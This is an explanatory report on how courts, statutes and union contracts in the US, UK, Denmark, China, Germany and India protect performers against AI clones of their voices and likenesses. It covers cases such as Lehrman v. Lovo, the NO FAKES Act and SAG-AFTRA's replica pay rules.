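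Sections 50 and 51 forbid anyone, including strangers, to use a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that this law did not cover replicas of living people, because New York passed separate rules in 2021 on replicas of the dead. Oetken disagreed, since courts had already applied the older law to digital images of living people. He also ruled that Lovo could not avoid the law by giving the clones invented names. People have only one year to sue, but he accepted that the year could restart when Lovo put the voices to new use.

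Unlike Midler, Lehrman and Sage only had to show that people could recognise their voices. That makes the New York law much more useful to ordinary performers, but it may still not cover most of what they lose. The uses Oetken relied on were mainly marketing, such as tutorials and investor presentations, and *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* casts doubt on whether selling the clone itself counts as a use for trade. If it doesn't, Lehrman could claim for the advertisements featuring Kyle Snow but perhaps not for the narration jobs he lost to the clone.

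The trademark ruling shows why courts hesitate to go further. Oetken worried that a broad right in the sound of a voice would let Lehrman or Sage sue a newcomer who happened to sound like them. He also distinguished between the harm from Lovo's advertising and the harm from its product. The product attracted customers because it was cheap, and federal false-advertising law offers no remedy for low-priced competition.

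The actors filed a new complaint on July 31, 2025, and Lovo again asked the judge to dismiss the case. The judge was due to hear arguments on June 16, 2026. But Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy on May 27, and the judge suspended the case the next day, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy* (2026). Under Chapter 7, a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. The judge does not appear to have restarted the case since.

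Lovo reported assets of $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The company had advertised that it built its software from thousands of voices. If 1,000 voice actors split those assets equally, each would receive about $245, less than Lovo paid Sage for her recordings.

In January 2026 David Greene, a former host of the American radio programme *Morning Edition*, sued Google in California. He says the male host of the podcasts generated by its NotebookLM software is an imitation of him. Google says it hired a professional actor for the voice. If Google is right, the court will have to decide how far it can protect one speaker's voice without preventing another speaker from selling a naturally similar one. The writers' suit over Grammarly's expert-review feature avoids this difficulty because it is about the use of their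 names.

### What the main state laws require

Since 2024, three states with large entertainment industries have passed laws aimed at replicas. The table sets them beside New York's older law.

| Law | What it covers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Knowingly publishing or distributing a person's voice or likeness, real or simulated, without permission | Court order, compensation for losses, and the user's profits |
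| California's AB 2602 | Contract terms that let a replica do work the performer would have done in person | A term that breaks the rules is unenforceable |
| California's AB 1836 | Replicas of dead personalities in films, programmes and recordings | $10,000 or actual losses, whichever is greater |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | A living person's name, picture or voice in advertising or trade | Court order and damages, with extra damages for knowing violations |
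| New York's replica contract law | Much the same contract terms as AB 2602 | A term that breaks the rules is unenforceable |
| New York Civil Rights Law, section 50-f | Replicas of dead performers, and commercial use of other dead personalities | $2,000 or actual losses, whichever is greater, plus profits |
| New York's synthetic-performer law | Advertisements that feature a synthetic performer without saying so | Penalty of $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation |

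The ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, comes closest to a general ban on unauthorised voice clones. It covers simulated voices as well as real ones and doesn't require the person to be famous. It also makes companies liable for distributing a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. This would cover an app that offered only an unauthorised clone of one singer, but probably not a general cloning service that users could misuse. Record companies can sue on behalf of artists signed exclusively to them.

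California's AB 2602 deals most directly with people who lose work to their own replicas. Since January 2025, it has made a contract term that lets a replica replace a performer's own work unenforceable, but only if the term lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer negotiating the replica terms nor a union contract that addresses replicas.

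If a narrator without a lawyer signs away her voice "for all purposes in all media", the publisher can't enforce that against her. But if the contract says that the publisher will use a clone to narrate the next twelve books in the series, the description is probably specific enough to enforce, and she loses the work even if her fee was $500. Neither AB 2602 nor New York's version sets a minimum payment or a time limit.

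The synthetic-performer law took effect in June 2026 and is the only one of these laws that covers characters who don't resemble any real person. Advertisers must disclose that the performer is synthetic, but they don't need anyone's consent, and any penalty goes to the state. Human actors would benefit only if the label put customers off. Conlon and Schwardmann's study gives little reason to expect this, since game buyers paid no more for human designs once they saw the labels.

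### Rights of estates

American states let heirs control the commercial use of a dead person's identity for different lengths of time. California gives them 70 years after the death and New York gives them 40. Tennessee gives them ten years, and their control then continues until they go two years without using the identity commercially. In December 2025, New York tightened its rules on consent for using a dead person's identity.

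Heirs can charge for a replica of a dead star until the star's publicity rights expire. After that, a studio can use the replica in place of a living actor without paying the heirs. James Dean died on September 30, 1955, so his 70 years of protection in California ended in 2025. Other states have longer terms, and a film distributed nationally may have to satisfy the strictest of them.

### The NO FAKES Act

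Congress has considered a federal replica law since 2023. The latest version, the US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would give everyone, famous or not, the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice and appearance. It would cover realistic computer-generated copies that people can readily identify as the person, but not prose style, working methods or human impressionists.

A company that knowingly published an unauthorised replica would owe $25,000 for each work, or the victim's losses plus its own profits, whichever was greater. An individual would owe at least $5,000 per work. These damages would strongly deter a publisher from cloning a narrator who charges $2,000 a book. If it knowingly cloned her for twelve audiobooks, it would owe at least $300,000, whereas hiring her would have cost $24,000. Labelling the audiobooks as AI-generated would not be a defence.

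Under the bill, websites that host other people's uploads could avoid liability by promptly removing replicas when the copied person complains and by blocking identical copies. Those that make no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. The bill has exceptions for news, documentaries, satire and parody.

Under the bill, a company would not be liable for a purely coincidental resemblance if the person complaining had no public recognition, or if their voice or face had no commercial value. An unknown narrator could therefore lose a case that a film star in the same position might win, though the star would still have to show that the company knew it was using an unauthorised replica. The bill would also not apply to conduct covered by a licence signed before it became law.

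The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. On September 30, Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut any senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected. He said it might apply to satire or the AI-generated images that President Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Chris Coons, the bill's other lead sponsor, said no other AI-related bill was as ready to pass.

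The bill appears to have made no progress since then and was not law in early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The bill would override state-law claims about replicas in films, music and other expressive works, except claims under laws that existed on January 2, 2025. That exception covers the ELVIS Act and California's two laws, but it may not cover the changes New York made in December 2025.

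### Can a person sign these rights away for good?

The right of publicity could be sold from the start. In *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953), two companies disputed the use of baseball players' pictures on cards sold with chewing gum. The court held that a player could grant one company the exclusive use of his picture, and that the company could then stop its rival from using it. Exclusivity made the player's permission worth more, but it also let someone else control his image. Tennessee law now calls the right "freely assignable", so a singer there can transfer it outright.

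Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania and the leading critic of this approach, argued in the *2024 Brace Lecture* (2025) that treating identity as something to trade risks taking away people's control over their own voices and faces. She worries that a studio or record company could obtain the right from a young performer with little bargaining power and then decide what the performer's replica does. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?*, she told lawmakers that "no one should own another person" when commenting on two early drafts in Congress.

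The US Copyright Office's July 2024 report on digital replicas recommended a federal law that would let people license their replicas but not transfer the right itself during their lifetime. It suggested limiting licences to no more than five to ten years. Rothman objected that the report still framed the problem in copyright terms.

The sponsors of NO FAKES adopted much of the Copyright Office's advice. Under their bill, nobody could transfer the right while alive. A licence could last at most ten years, or five for a child, and would have to describe the intended uses with reasonable precision. C-IP2, a research centre at George Mason University, describes these limits as protection against bad deals. The limits would not apply to licences under a union contract that addresses replicas.

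Rothman welcomed the 2024 bill's ban on transfers, but argued in Right of Publicity Roadmap's *NO FAKES Act Introduced in Senate* that broad licences would undercut it. An exclusive licence for every use can leave a performer with almost as little control as a sale would. She repeated the warning about the 2025 version.

The sponsors have responded mainly by changing the bill's text. The version they introduced in May 2026 would have let an "authorized representative", such as a manager, sign a replica licence for a living adult. The committee's version requires the person's own signature and stops creditors from taking the right through bankruptcy or a court order. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, still thinks the limits on licences are too weak, according to Complete Music Update (2026).

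A ban on permanent deals also hurts performers who need money now, because a shorter licence sells for much less. If a replica will earn $1,000 a year indefinitely, and a buyer discounts future income by 5% a year, a permanent licence is worth $20,000 and a ten-year licence about $7,700. In return, the performer could bargain again after ten years, when both sides would know what the replica earns. That is valuable if she has become famous by then, but worth little if good synthetic voices have become almost free.

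Even after the licence expired, a company could also keep selling recordings and films it had already made with the replica, if the licence's terms allowed. It could therefore generate several thousand songs or audiobooks in the tenth year and sell them for decades. Unlike the record companies that stockpiled music before the 1948 strike, it would not have to pay anyone to perform.

Estates would face fewer limits. Heirs could sell the right outright, and the ten-year cap on licences would no longer apply. Protection would last ten years after death and be renewable for five-year periods, up to a maximum of 70 years, if the owner showed that the voice or likeness was still in public use. The committee added that keeping an old film or record on sale would be enough, so protection for most stars would probably last the full 70 years.

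### Does AI output dilute an author's market?

Novelists have no equivalent right over their style. The Copyright Office considered recommending one in 2024 and decided against it, so authors have instead challenged the copying of their books to train AI.

AI companies reply that training is fair use, an exception that lets people copy a work without permission in some circumstances. Judges weigh four factors, and the last is the effect on the market for the original. Normally this means substitution, where a reader takes a pirated copy instead of buying the book. Under the market-dilution argument, a model can also harm an author by producing so many competing books that fewer people find or buy hers, even if none of their sentences match hers.

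Two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed within two days in June 2025 about whether copyright law protects authors from competition by AI trained on their books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup said it does not, and compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching children to write creates competitors. He ruled that training was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for the piracy and not for any sales the authors lost to AI.

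In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because one company can use a model to produce competing work on a scale that pupils could not. He thought this dilution of the market would often defeat a fair-use defence. But the 13 authors suing Meta had barely raised the argument and had offered no real evidence for it, so he ruled for Meta. The Copyright Office had also accepted, in a draft report the month before, that dilution could count against fair use, including dilution by works that imitate an author's style. Neither judge's ruling binds other courts.

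Chhabria expected dilution to harm famous authors less than newcomers, because readers look for famous authors by name. Adler's theory of fame implies the same. The authors best able to pay for a lawsuit may therefore have the weakest evidence of harm.

The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues supports writers' claim that AI can imitate them cheaply and well, but it didn't measure book purchases. To prove dilution, writers would need to show that sales fell more in the genres or styles AI can imitate well than in those it can't, after accounting for everything else that affects sales.

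If courts accept the argument, it would cover more than the right of publicity does. A romance novelist could count sales lost to thousands of generated romances that don't sound like her or anyone else, if the company had copied her books to train the model that produced those romances. Voice actors would benefit less, because their clients usually own the recordings. An author whose books the company never copied would have no claim, even if the same generated novels ruined her sales.

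## How do other countries protect a person's face and voice?

A voice actor's chance of stopping an AI clone of her voice depends heavily on where she lives. Chinese and German law protect her voice as part of her personality, and courts in both countries have awarded money to people whose voices were cloned with AI. The United Kingdom gives her no such right, so she has to rely on laws written for other purposes. Denmark's parliament is considering a bill that would protect everyone, famous or not.

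### What a copied performer can do in Britain

The UK Government's March 2026 *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* calls the existing law a patchwork. For someone who has lost work to a clone, the most relevant parts are passing off, performers' rights and data protection.

Passing off lets a business sue anyone who misleads customers about who made or endorsed a product. The claimant has to prove that she has a commercial reputation, that the other side's conduct was likely to mislead customers, and that this harmed her. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won such a case after a radio station altered a photograph of him for a promotional brochure, replacing the mobile phone in his hand with a radio. The trial judge awarded him £2,000. In 2003 the Court of Appeal raised this to £25,000, the least he would have charged for an endorsement.

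No British court has yet applied passing off to an AI replica. A documentary used a recreation of the actor Stephen Fry's voice without his permission, and he might have a good claim if viewers thought he had narrated it. A little-known narrator probably wouldn't, because few customers recognise her. Labelling the voice as AI-generated might also defeat a claim, since listeners who know this may not have been misled. A label would not be a defence under the American NO FAKES bill.

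Performers' rights don't require fame. They let a performer control recordings of her live performances and copies of those recordings, usually for 50 years, or 70 for released sound recordings. But when a clone of her voice reads a new book, the audio contains no recording of her. She might object that the company copied her old recordings to build the clone, unless she had signed that right over to a producer. The UK Government has heard anecdotally that performers often sign it over.

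Data protection law applies because a recording of an identifiable person is personal data. That person can object to a company's use of it, ask the company to delete it, and claim compensation for financial loss or distress if the company broke the rules. But the law firm Macfarlanes, in *Protect yourself at all times*, finds no clear basis in these rules for stopping someone from making or selling a replica. The performers' union Equity told the government that the courts don't enforce the rules properly.

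These laws give an ordinary performer little protection, as Gayanne Potter's case shows. ScotRail used a synthetic version of her voice for its announcements. Few passengers could have named her, so passing off would have been a weak claim. The announcements were new, so performers' rights probably didn't cover them. That left data protection law and an argument about what her contract with ReadSpeaker allowed.

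### The delayed consultation and Equity's letter

In March 2026 a House of Lords committee recommended new statutory protection against unauthorised replicas (Ashfords, *AI, copyright and digital replicas*, 2026). That month the UK government promised to open a consultation in the summer (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On September 1, a few days after a group of actors had called for a law against voice cloning, it said again that it would consult (Figueiredo, *UK govt to consult on AI digital replicas*, 2026). Six weeks later the consultation hadn't opened, and Caroline Dinenage, the chair of the Commons culture committee, wrote to ask when it would and which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, October 2026).

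In September, Equity asked the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, for personality rights in a response to her party conference speech (Equity, 2026). In November it sent her an open letter, which had more than 6,000 signatures by November 30, including those of Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet (Bryant, 2026). Equity sent the letter while its members were voting on a new agreement with film and television producers (The A.V. Club, 2026).

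The letter, which Megaphone UK hosts as *Protect Performers*, calls for everyone to have a right over their voice, likeness, mannerisms and movements that they could use to prevent malicious replicas. Including mannerisms and movements makes this right broader than NO FAKES, which covers only voice and appearance. The letter says there are "no protections in place". This is an exaggeration, but only a slight one for people who aren't famous.

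The letter doesn't mention payment, how long a licence could last, or whether a performer could sell the right outright. These terms would determine whether she keeps any of the income from a replica she has agreed to. In the government's earlier consultation on AI and copyright, some performers wanted a right that they couldn't transfer, while the organisations that represent performers commercially often wanted a transferable one.

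Film and technology companies mostly oppose a new right. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, told the government that even a narrow law could discourage storytelling and parody. Pact, the British producers' association, preferred rules requiring AI companies to disclose what they train on. Those rules would help a narrator find out that a company had used her recordings, but wouldn't give her a right to stop it from cloning her voice. Anthropic warned against rules broad enough to impede new creative work. Representatives of production companies also questioned whether replicas always displace anyone. That doubt is reasonable for a de-aged film star, who is still paid for the role, but less so for train announcements.

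The most ambitious British proposal comes from Chi Onwurah, a backbench MP. In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, she described a bill she planned to introduce on September 9, 2026, which would ban making a "digital twin" of anyone without their explicit consent. Her provisional definition includes simulations of a person's "cognitive performance", knowledge and personality, so it could cover a skill replica, which the other laws and proposals described here would not. Onwurah planned to use the ten-minute rule, which lets an MP propose a bill in a short speech. Bills introduced this way rarely become law.

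### Denmark's bill

Denmark's government introduced a deepfake bill on October 8, 2026, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The bill would ban sharing lifelike digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without consent, but it still needed parliament's approval, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026).

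Nine parties agreed on the plan on June 26, 2025, according to a document from Folketinget, the Danish parliament. The government then had to notify the European Commission, which sent comments in February 2026 (IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes*, 2026). In January 2026, the European Parliament's research service still expected the changes to take effect that July (EPRS, 2026).

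The earlier draft protected performers against imitations of their performances, and everyone against imitations of their personal characteristics (Mondaq's *The Danish Copyright Act*). Unlike passing off, neither protection requires showing that customers were misled.

The draft relied on the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to act on reports of illegal content. A narrator who found a clone of her voice on a video site could report it, and a site that ignored valid reports would risk a fine. According to the EPRS, a report must show why the content is illegal. This is currently difficult for a copied voice, but the new right would give her a simple legal basis to cite. Caricature, satire, parody and pastiche would generally stay legal.

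The draft has two weaknesses for someone who has lost work. It applies only in Denmark, so a platform could remove a video there and keep showing it everywhere else, according to Kulturministeriet, the culture ministry. It also targets sharing, so it might not cover a company that cloned a narrator for training videos shown only to its own staff, even though she would still have lost the job. People who are copied could sue for compensation, but a court would decide the amount, whereas NO FAKES would set a sum for each work.

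### China's first award for a cloned voice

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, protects a person's voice by applying its rules on portraits. Those rules forbid making or using a recognisable image of a person without consent, and they expressly mention digital forgery.

The Beijing Internet Court first applied these protections to an AI voice in April 2024. A voice actor surnamed Yin had recorded audio for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings. The company passed the recordings to a software company, which used them to build a text-to-speech product. An app then sold the voice to the public, and Yin found out when she heard her voice in videos she had not recorded.

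The companies argued that the owner of the recordings had given them permission. The court held that owning a recording doesn't include the right to let others turn the speaker's voice into an AI product, and that the companies needed Yin's consent for that. She didn't have to be famous, as long as listeners could connect the synthetic voice with her by its tone, intonation and way of speaking.

This ruling gives voice actors, who seldom own their recordings, a protection that British and American law lack. A contract that gives a client the recordings "for all purposes" may allow the client to play them forever, but under the Beijing court's reasoning it would not by itself allow the client to clone the voice. Potter might have had a stronger case in Beijing, but only if her contract did not clearly permit a synthetic voice.

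The court ordered the media company and the software company, which had made the clone, to pay Yin 250,000 yuan, about $35,000 at the time. The app's operator, which sold the clone to the public, had to apologise but paid nothing, because it had bought the voice from a seller that appeared to have the rights. If the companies that made the clone had gone bankrupt, as Lovo did, Yin might have received only the apology.

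Chinese law may also help people who agreed to be copied. Under the portrait rules, a court must interpret an unclear licence in favour of the person portrayed. If the contract sets no time limit, either side can end it after giving reasonable notice. If courts apply these rules in full to voices, a narrator who sold her voice for a single payment under a vaguely worded contract could withdraw it later. A buyer can prevent this by specifying a long fixed term.

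### Germany's notional fee, and an Indian order against toolmakers

German courts have long recognised a general personality right, which they derive from the constitution's protection of human dignity and personal freedom. It covers a person's voice as well as their name and face. If somebody uses any of these commercially without permission, the person can claim the fee that the two sides would reasonably have agreed, without having to prove that they lost a job or would have accepted an offer.

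In August 2025 a Berlin regional court ruled in favour of Manfred Lehmann, the German dubbing voice of Bruce Willis, in a case about an AI voice clone. A YouTuber had used an AI voice that sounded like Lehmann's in two political videos, which also promoted the YouTuber's online shop. Viewers commented that they recognised the voice. The court rejected the argument that the videos were satire, because they used the voice to attract attention and did not comment on Lehmann. It awarded him €2,000 for each video, plus legal costs.

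If a studio replaced Lehmann with a licensed clone of Willis's own voice speaking German, he would lose far more work but have no claim.

Indian courts have gone further than German ones in one respect, by acting directly against the makers of cloning tools. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court ordered several companies to stop offering software that converted any recording into the voice of the singer Arijit Singh. One such order can prevent thousands of clones, whereas Lehmann's case concerned two videos. But the order was interim, made before any trial, and awarded no money. India has no statute on personality rights, and its judges have developed them mainly in cases brought by celebrities, so the order does little for an ordinary dubbing artist.

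### How the awards compare with professional fees

Yin's award of 250,000 yuan is large by the standards of her trade. Shen Anyu, the narrator from Xuzhou, earned about 10,000 yuan in an ordinary month before he lost his work to voice clones, so the award equals about two years of his income. At his best rate of ten yuan per 100 characters, it would have paid for 2.5 million characters of script, or about 170 hours of speech. An app with many customers could generate that much in a day.

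The court intended Lehmann's €4,000 to be close to an ordinary fee. The €2,000 for each YouTube video is about two fifths of the $6,000 that a national American advertising campaign might pay. Irvine's £25,000 was based on similar reasoning, but was much higher because he was a racing driver whom companies already paid for endorsements. By the same method, a narrator who charges £300 for a training video could expect about £300 for one made with a clone of their voice.

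An award of the usual fee also does little to discourage copying. Suppose a publisher can hire a narrator for $2,000 a book or clone her voice without asking, and one copied narrator in ten finds out and wins the usual fee. Cloning then costs the publisher an average of $200 a book in damages, plus some legal costs, which is still much less than hiring her. If the publisher instead owed the $25,000 per work that NO FAKES would impose on a company, the average would be $2,500, and hiring her would be cheaper.

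Few narrators would sue over £300 in any case. Yin's award was big enough to justify a lawsuit, partly because the court considered how widely the product had spread and what similar products were worth, as well as what a session would have cost. But the award only covered past use. No court in any of these countries would make her clients pay her if they switched to a licensed synthetic voice.

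## What have performers' unions won, and what must a producer pay for a replica?

Union contracts set the price of a replica in advance, whereas a court usually sets one only after somebody has made a replica without permission. Some contracts also require producers to pay for synthetic performers or justify using them, which none of the laws described so far require. But these contracts bind only the employers who sign them, and a narrator who records training videos for small companies seldom works under one.

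When a producer uses a replica in place of a live performance, the contract needs a unit for calculating the performer's pay. In the United States, SAG-AFTRA's film and television contract uses the number of days the performer would have worked, its commercials contract uses the number of finished commercials, and its video game contract uses the number of lines of dialogue.

### The 2023 film and television contract

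SAG-AFTRA agreed to its first detailed replica rules with the big studios at the end of its 2023 strike, which was partly about AI. For an employment-based digital replica, the producer estimates in good faith how many days the performer would have needed to play the new scenes herself, and pays her daily rate for those days. If an actor who earns $2,000 a day would have needed three days, the producer owes her $6,000, even if software generates the scenes in an afternoon. The producer must get new consent and pay a new fee to use the replica in a different film.

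This rule removes most of the incentive to use a replica just to avoid paying the actor. The producer still saves on the other costs of filming, such as the crew and the location. The producer also estimates how many days the scenes would have taken. If it decides on two, the actor loses $2,000 and may have little evidence to dispute the estimate.

The 2023 contract gave actors less protection when a replica was created independently, such as one the actor already owned. The producer needed the actor's consent and had to pay into the union's benefit funds, but the fee was negotiable, with no minimum. A producer could also use a replica to dub an actor's performance into another language without asking her, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

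### The 2025 commercials contract

SAG-AFTRA (2025) and the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for advertisers and their agencies, signed a memorandum in May 2025 that covers replicas in much more detail. It runs through March 2028.

A producer that wants to record a performance to make a replica should ask the performer at least 48 hours beforehand, or 24 hours if it hires her at short notice. It also has to give her a reasonably specific description of how it will use the replica. The memorandum gives the example of an actor in a yogurt commercial who agrees that her replica may float, to show how light the yogurt is. Her consent covers a later commercial in which the replica rides a magic carpet, but the producer would have to ask again for one in which it meditates on a mountaintop.

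A performer can consent in advance to future commercials only if they are for the same advertiser and product line and go into production while the producer still has the right to run the original. That right lasts up to 24 months.

If a producer first asks an actor to consent to a replica on the day of the shoot and she refuses, the producer can end her engagement and pay her for that day only. An actor who needs the job therefore has a strong reason to agree.

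A producer owes an actor 1.5 session fees for each new commercial in which her replica does what she would otherwise have done in person, plus the usual fees for showing the commercial. A session fee is the union minimum for making one commercial. The actor gets nothing extra if she has already negotiated pay high enough to cover the replica's work.

When the producer's right to run the commercials ends, it has to delete the replica and confirm the deletion in writing within 90 days, unless the performer has agreed in writing to let it keep the replica. It can keep the finished commercials. Any consent to make new performances is suspended during a strike over the commercials contract.

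Two further rules protect performers who might lose work to somebody else's replica. SAG-AFTRA forbids its members to let their replicas appear in non-union productions of the kinds its contracts cover, which stops members from undercutting union rates. And a producer must hire 45 union extras for a day's filming, not counting replicas, before it can hire non-union extras.

### The price of one commercial, live and by replica

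The commercials contract publishes its streaming fees, so we can price a job in which an actor plays a main part in one commercial that runs only on streaming platforms. The streaming fees below come from the memorandum, and the $800 session fee is chosen for the example. Whether the producer uses the live actor or a replica, it can subtract one session fee from what it owes for streaming, according to SAG-AFTRA's *2025 Commercials Contracts* (2025). The live actor therefore costs the streaming fee, and the replica costs half a session fee, or $400, more.

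| Time on streaming platforms | Actor in person | Her replica | Extra cost of the replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | $1,300 | $1,700 | 31% |
| 13 weeks | $3,000 | $3,400 | 13% |
| One year | $10,000 | $10,400 | 4% |

Contributions to the union's benefit plans add as much as 23.5% to each figure. The table leaves out holding fees, which the producer pays to keep the right to run the commercial, because they are the same in both cases. If the producer needs a separate day to scan the actor, it owes her another session fee.

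The producer never pays the actor less for using her replica than for filming her, but can still save a lot by not having to film. If a day of filming costs $20,000 apart from the actor's pay, using the replica for the one-year commercial saves the producer $19,600, minus the cost of generating the scene. The actor earns $400 more and has the day free, but the crew lose a day's work.

### Charges for synthetic performers in commercials

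Under the commercials contract, a generated character counts as a synthetic performer only if no human performer provides its voice. A producer may not use one "primarily or materially for reasons of economy". A producer that does so must pay the union's health and pension plans the amount a human would have earned. If the producer has another reason, the character can normally appear only alongside at least one human in a main role, and the producer must still pay a charge to the plans.

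The size of that charge is unclear. The producer pays 1.5 session fees plus benefit contributions, but the clause also mentions the fees a human would have earned from showings of the commercial. For the one-year commercial above, the producer would owe about $12,800 if those fees are due in full, or about $3,600 if only a percentage of them is due as contributions. DLA Piper's *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs transform in the digital age* (2025), a summary by the advertisers' negotiators, repeats the ambiguous wording.

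The first reading fits SAG-AFTRA's statement that the contract "removed economic advantages for the use of synthetic performers". But it would make the penalty for using a synthetic performer to save money no higher than the normal charge, which makes little sense unless the producer owes both the penalty and the charge.

There is also a gap for commercials with no human performers, where the producer and the union negotiate the contribution, "if any". An advertiser that replaces both actors in a two-person commercial might therefore negotiate the charge down to nothing, though it would have to pay if it replaced only one.

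A producer that gives an AI system an actor's name, picture or recording to create a synthetic performer needs her consent and must pay her at least one session fee. It also needs the union's consent before training AI on performances given under the contract.

### The video game strike and pay by the line

SAG-AFTRA began negotiating a new video game contract in October 2022 and went on strike on July 26, 2024. By then the two sides had settled many other issues. The union said that employers would not promise in clear and enforceable language to protect every performer under the contract from AI, according to Slator's *Screen Actors Guild’s New Game Localization Contract Limits AI Use for Dubbing*. The strike lasted just under a year. Frankfurt Kurnit's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved By Members* (2025) reported that 95% of voting members approved a new contract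 in July 2025. The contract runs until October 2028.

Game companies pay for a replica of a performer's voice by the line, with a line being about ten words, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. If the replica speaks 3,000 words of new dialogue, the company pays for about 300 lines. Paying by the line avoids arguments over how long the performer would have taken in a studio, which the film contract lets the producer estimate.

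Counting lines doesn't work for a character that makes up its dialogue as people play, because nobody knows in advance how much it will say. The contract calls this real-time generation and sets a higher minimum of 7.5 times the standard rate, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*. A fixed minimum is simple, but like a buyout, it may leave the performer with no further payment if players are still talking to the character five years later, unless she negotiated for it.

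Within 90 days of releasing a game, the company has to report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the performer's pay. This helps because she has no other practical way to count her lines in a long game. The company also has to tell her in advance whether it plans real-time generation and whether the replica will use profanity or racial slurs. For most uses, it can't get her consent for future games when it first hires her. Performers can also suspend their consent during a strike.

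Performers have the least protection from independently created replicas, which a game company can make from recordings that the contract doesn't cover or by giving an AI system the performer's name. The company usually needs the performer's consent, but the fee is negotiable. In *SAG-AFTRA’s New Video Game Agreement*, an alert republished by Mondaq, the law firm Davis+Gilbert says it expects this to attract producers who want to cut costs.

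### The 2026 film and television contract

SAG-AFTRA dealt with that weakness and several others in the film and television contract that followed. The union reached a deal on May 2, 2026, without a strike, with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios and streaming companies. More than 90% of voting members approved it in June, though only about 19% of eligible members voted, according to *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026). The contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030, a year longer than usual.

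The table uses the Association of Talent Agents' summary to compare the main replica rules with those of 2023.

| Issue | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from ordinary footage, without a scan | No explicit rule | Same rules as for a scanned replica |
| Pay for an independently created replica | Open to negotiation | At least the minimum for an actor hired by the day, plus residuals if a human would earn them |
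| Using a replica to dub a performance into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts on or after July 1, 2027 |
| Using a replica during a strike | No specific ban | Banned where the use needs consent and the performer could refuse to work |

Without the new wording on scans, a studio that built a replica of an actor from a film's own footage might have argued that the replica wasn't employment-based because the studio never scanned the actor, and that the actor therefore had no right to consent or be paid.

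The 2026 contract also closes a gap involving scripts. Producers can use a replica to alter a performance without asking the actor again, as long as the result stays within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". Previously, a producer could have rewritten a scene after filming, generated the new version and argued that it was "scripted". Now a script counts only if the actor received it by the last day she performed the scene.

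The day-performer minimum mainly helps actors who are not famous, since a star would charge far more. The Association of Talent Agents describes it as the minimum for using the replica and doesn't mention a rate for each day of work replaced. If the clause works that way, an actor who doesn't negotiate could get one day's pay for a part that would have taken her ten days, whereas she would be paid for all ten if the replica were employment-based. Residuals would make up some of the difference if the film does well.

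From July 2027, the dubbing rule lets an American star stop a studio from making her replica speak German. Her refusal would protect the German actor who normally dubs her, but he has no say if she agrees. German dubbing actors have separately been in dispute with Netflix over the use of their recordings to train AI.

### Strikes, sales and AI training

The 2026 contract stops producers from using a striker's replica in their place, but only where the use needs consent and the performer could have refused to work. Producers can still make alterations that need no consent. The clause covers only replicas of real people, so it would not by itself stop a studio from using synthetic performers.

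A studio that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer treats the performer. It can pass on that responsibility only if the buyer promises in writing to follow the contract and the union is satisfied that the buyer can pay. The union has 21 days to answer and can't unreasonably refuse. If the studio hasn't passed on the responsibility and the buyer goes bankrupt, as Lovo did, the performer could still claim from the studio.

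Some of the other protections are weaker than they sound. The producer must have an "articulable business reason" before asking to scan a performer, but doesn't automatically have to tell her what it is. The producer must also restrict access to the replica to people with a legitimate business need and take commercially reasonable steps to keep it secure.

The training clause is also limited. A studio that sells an outside company a licence to train a public AI system on its films must notify the union and, if asked, discuss the deal, including payment, "if any". The union can't veto the licence, whereas the commercials contract requires the union's consent. The studio doesn't have to give notice if it trains a system only for its own use or licenses its films to a company in the same corporate group.

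### How the Tilly tax became a test of value

The most ambitious proposal SAG-AFTRA was expected to make in the 2026 film talks was the "Tilly tax", named after Tilly Norwood, the synthetic performer presented in Zurich in 2025. A producer that used a synthetic performer would have paid a fund as much as it would have paid a union member for the part, which would have removed any saving on actors' pay. Like the musicians' fund of the 1940s, this would have raised money for performers as a group, since nobody can say which actor would have been hired.

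Two studio sources told TheWrap, in *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, that the idea was a nonstarter because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Studios have generally resisted contract terms for technology they haven't yet used.

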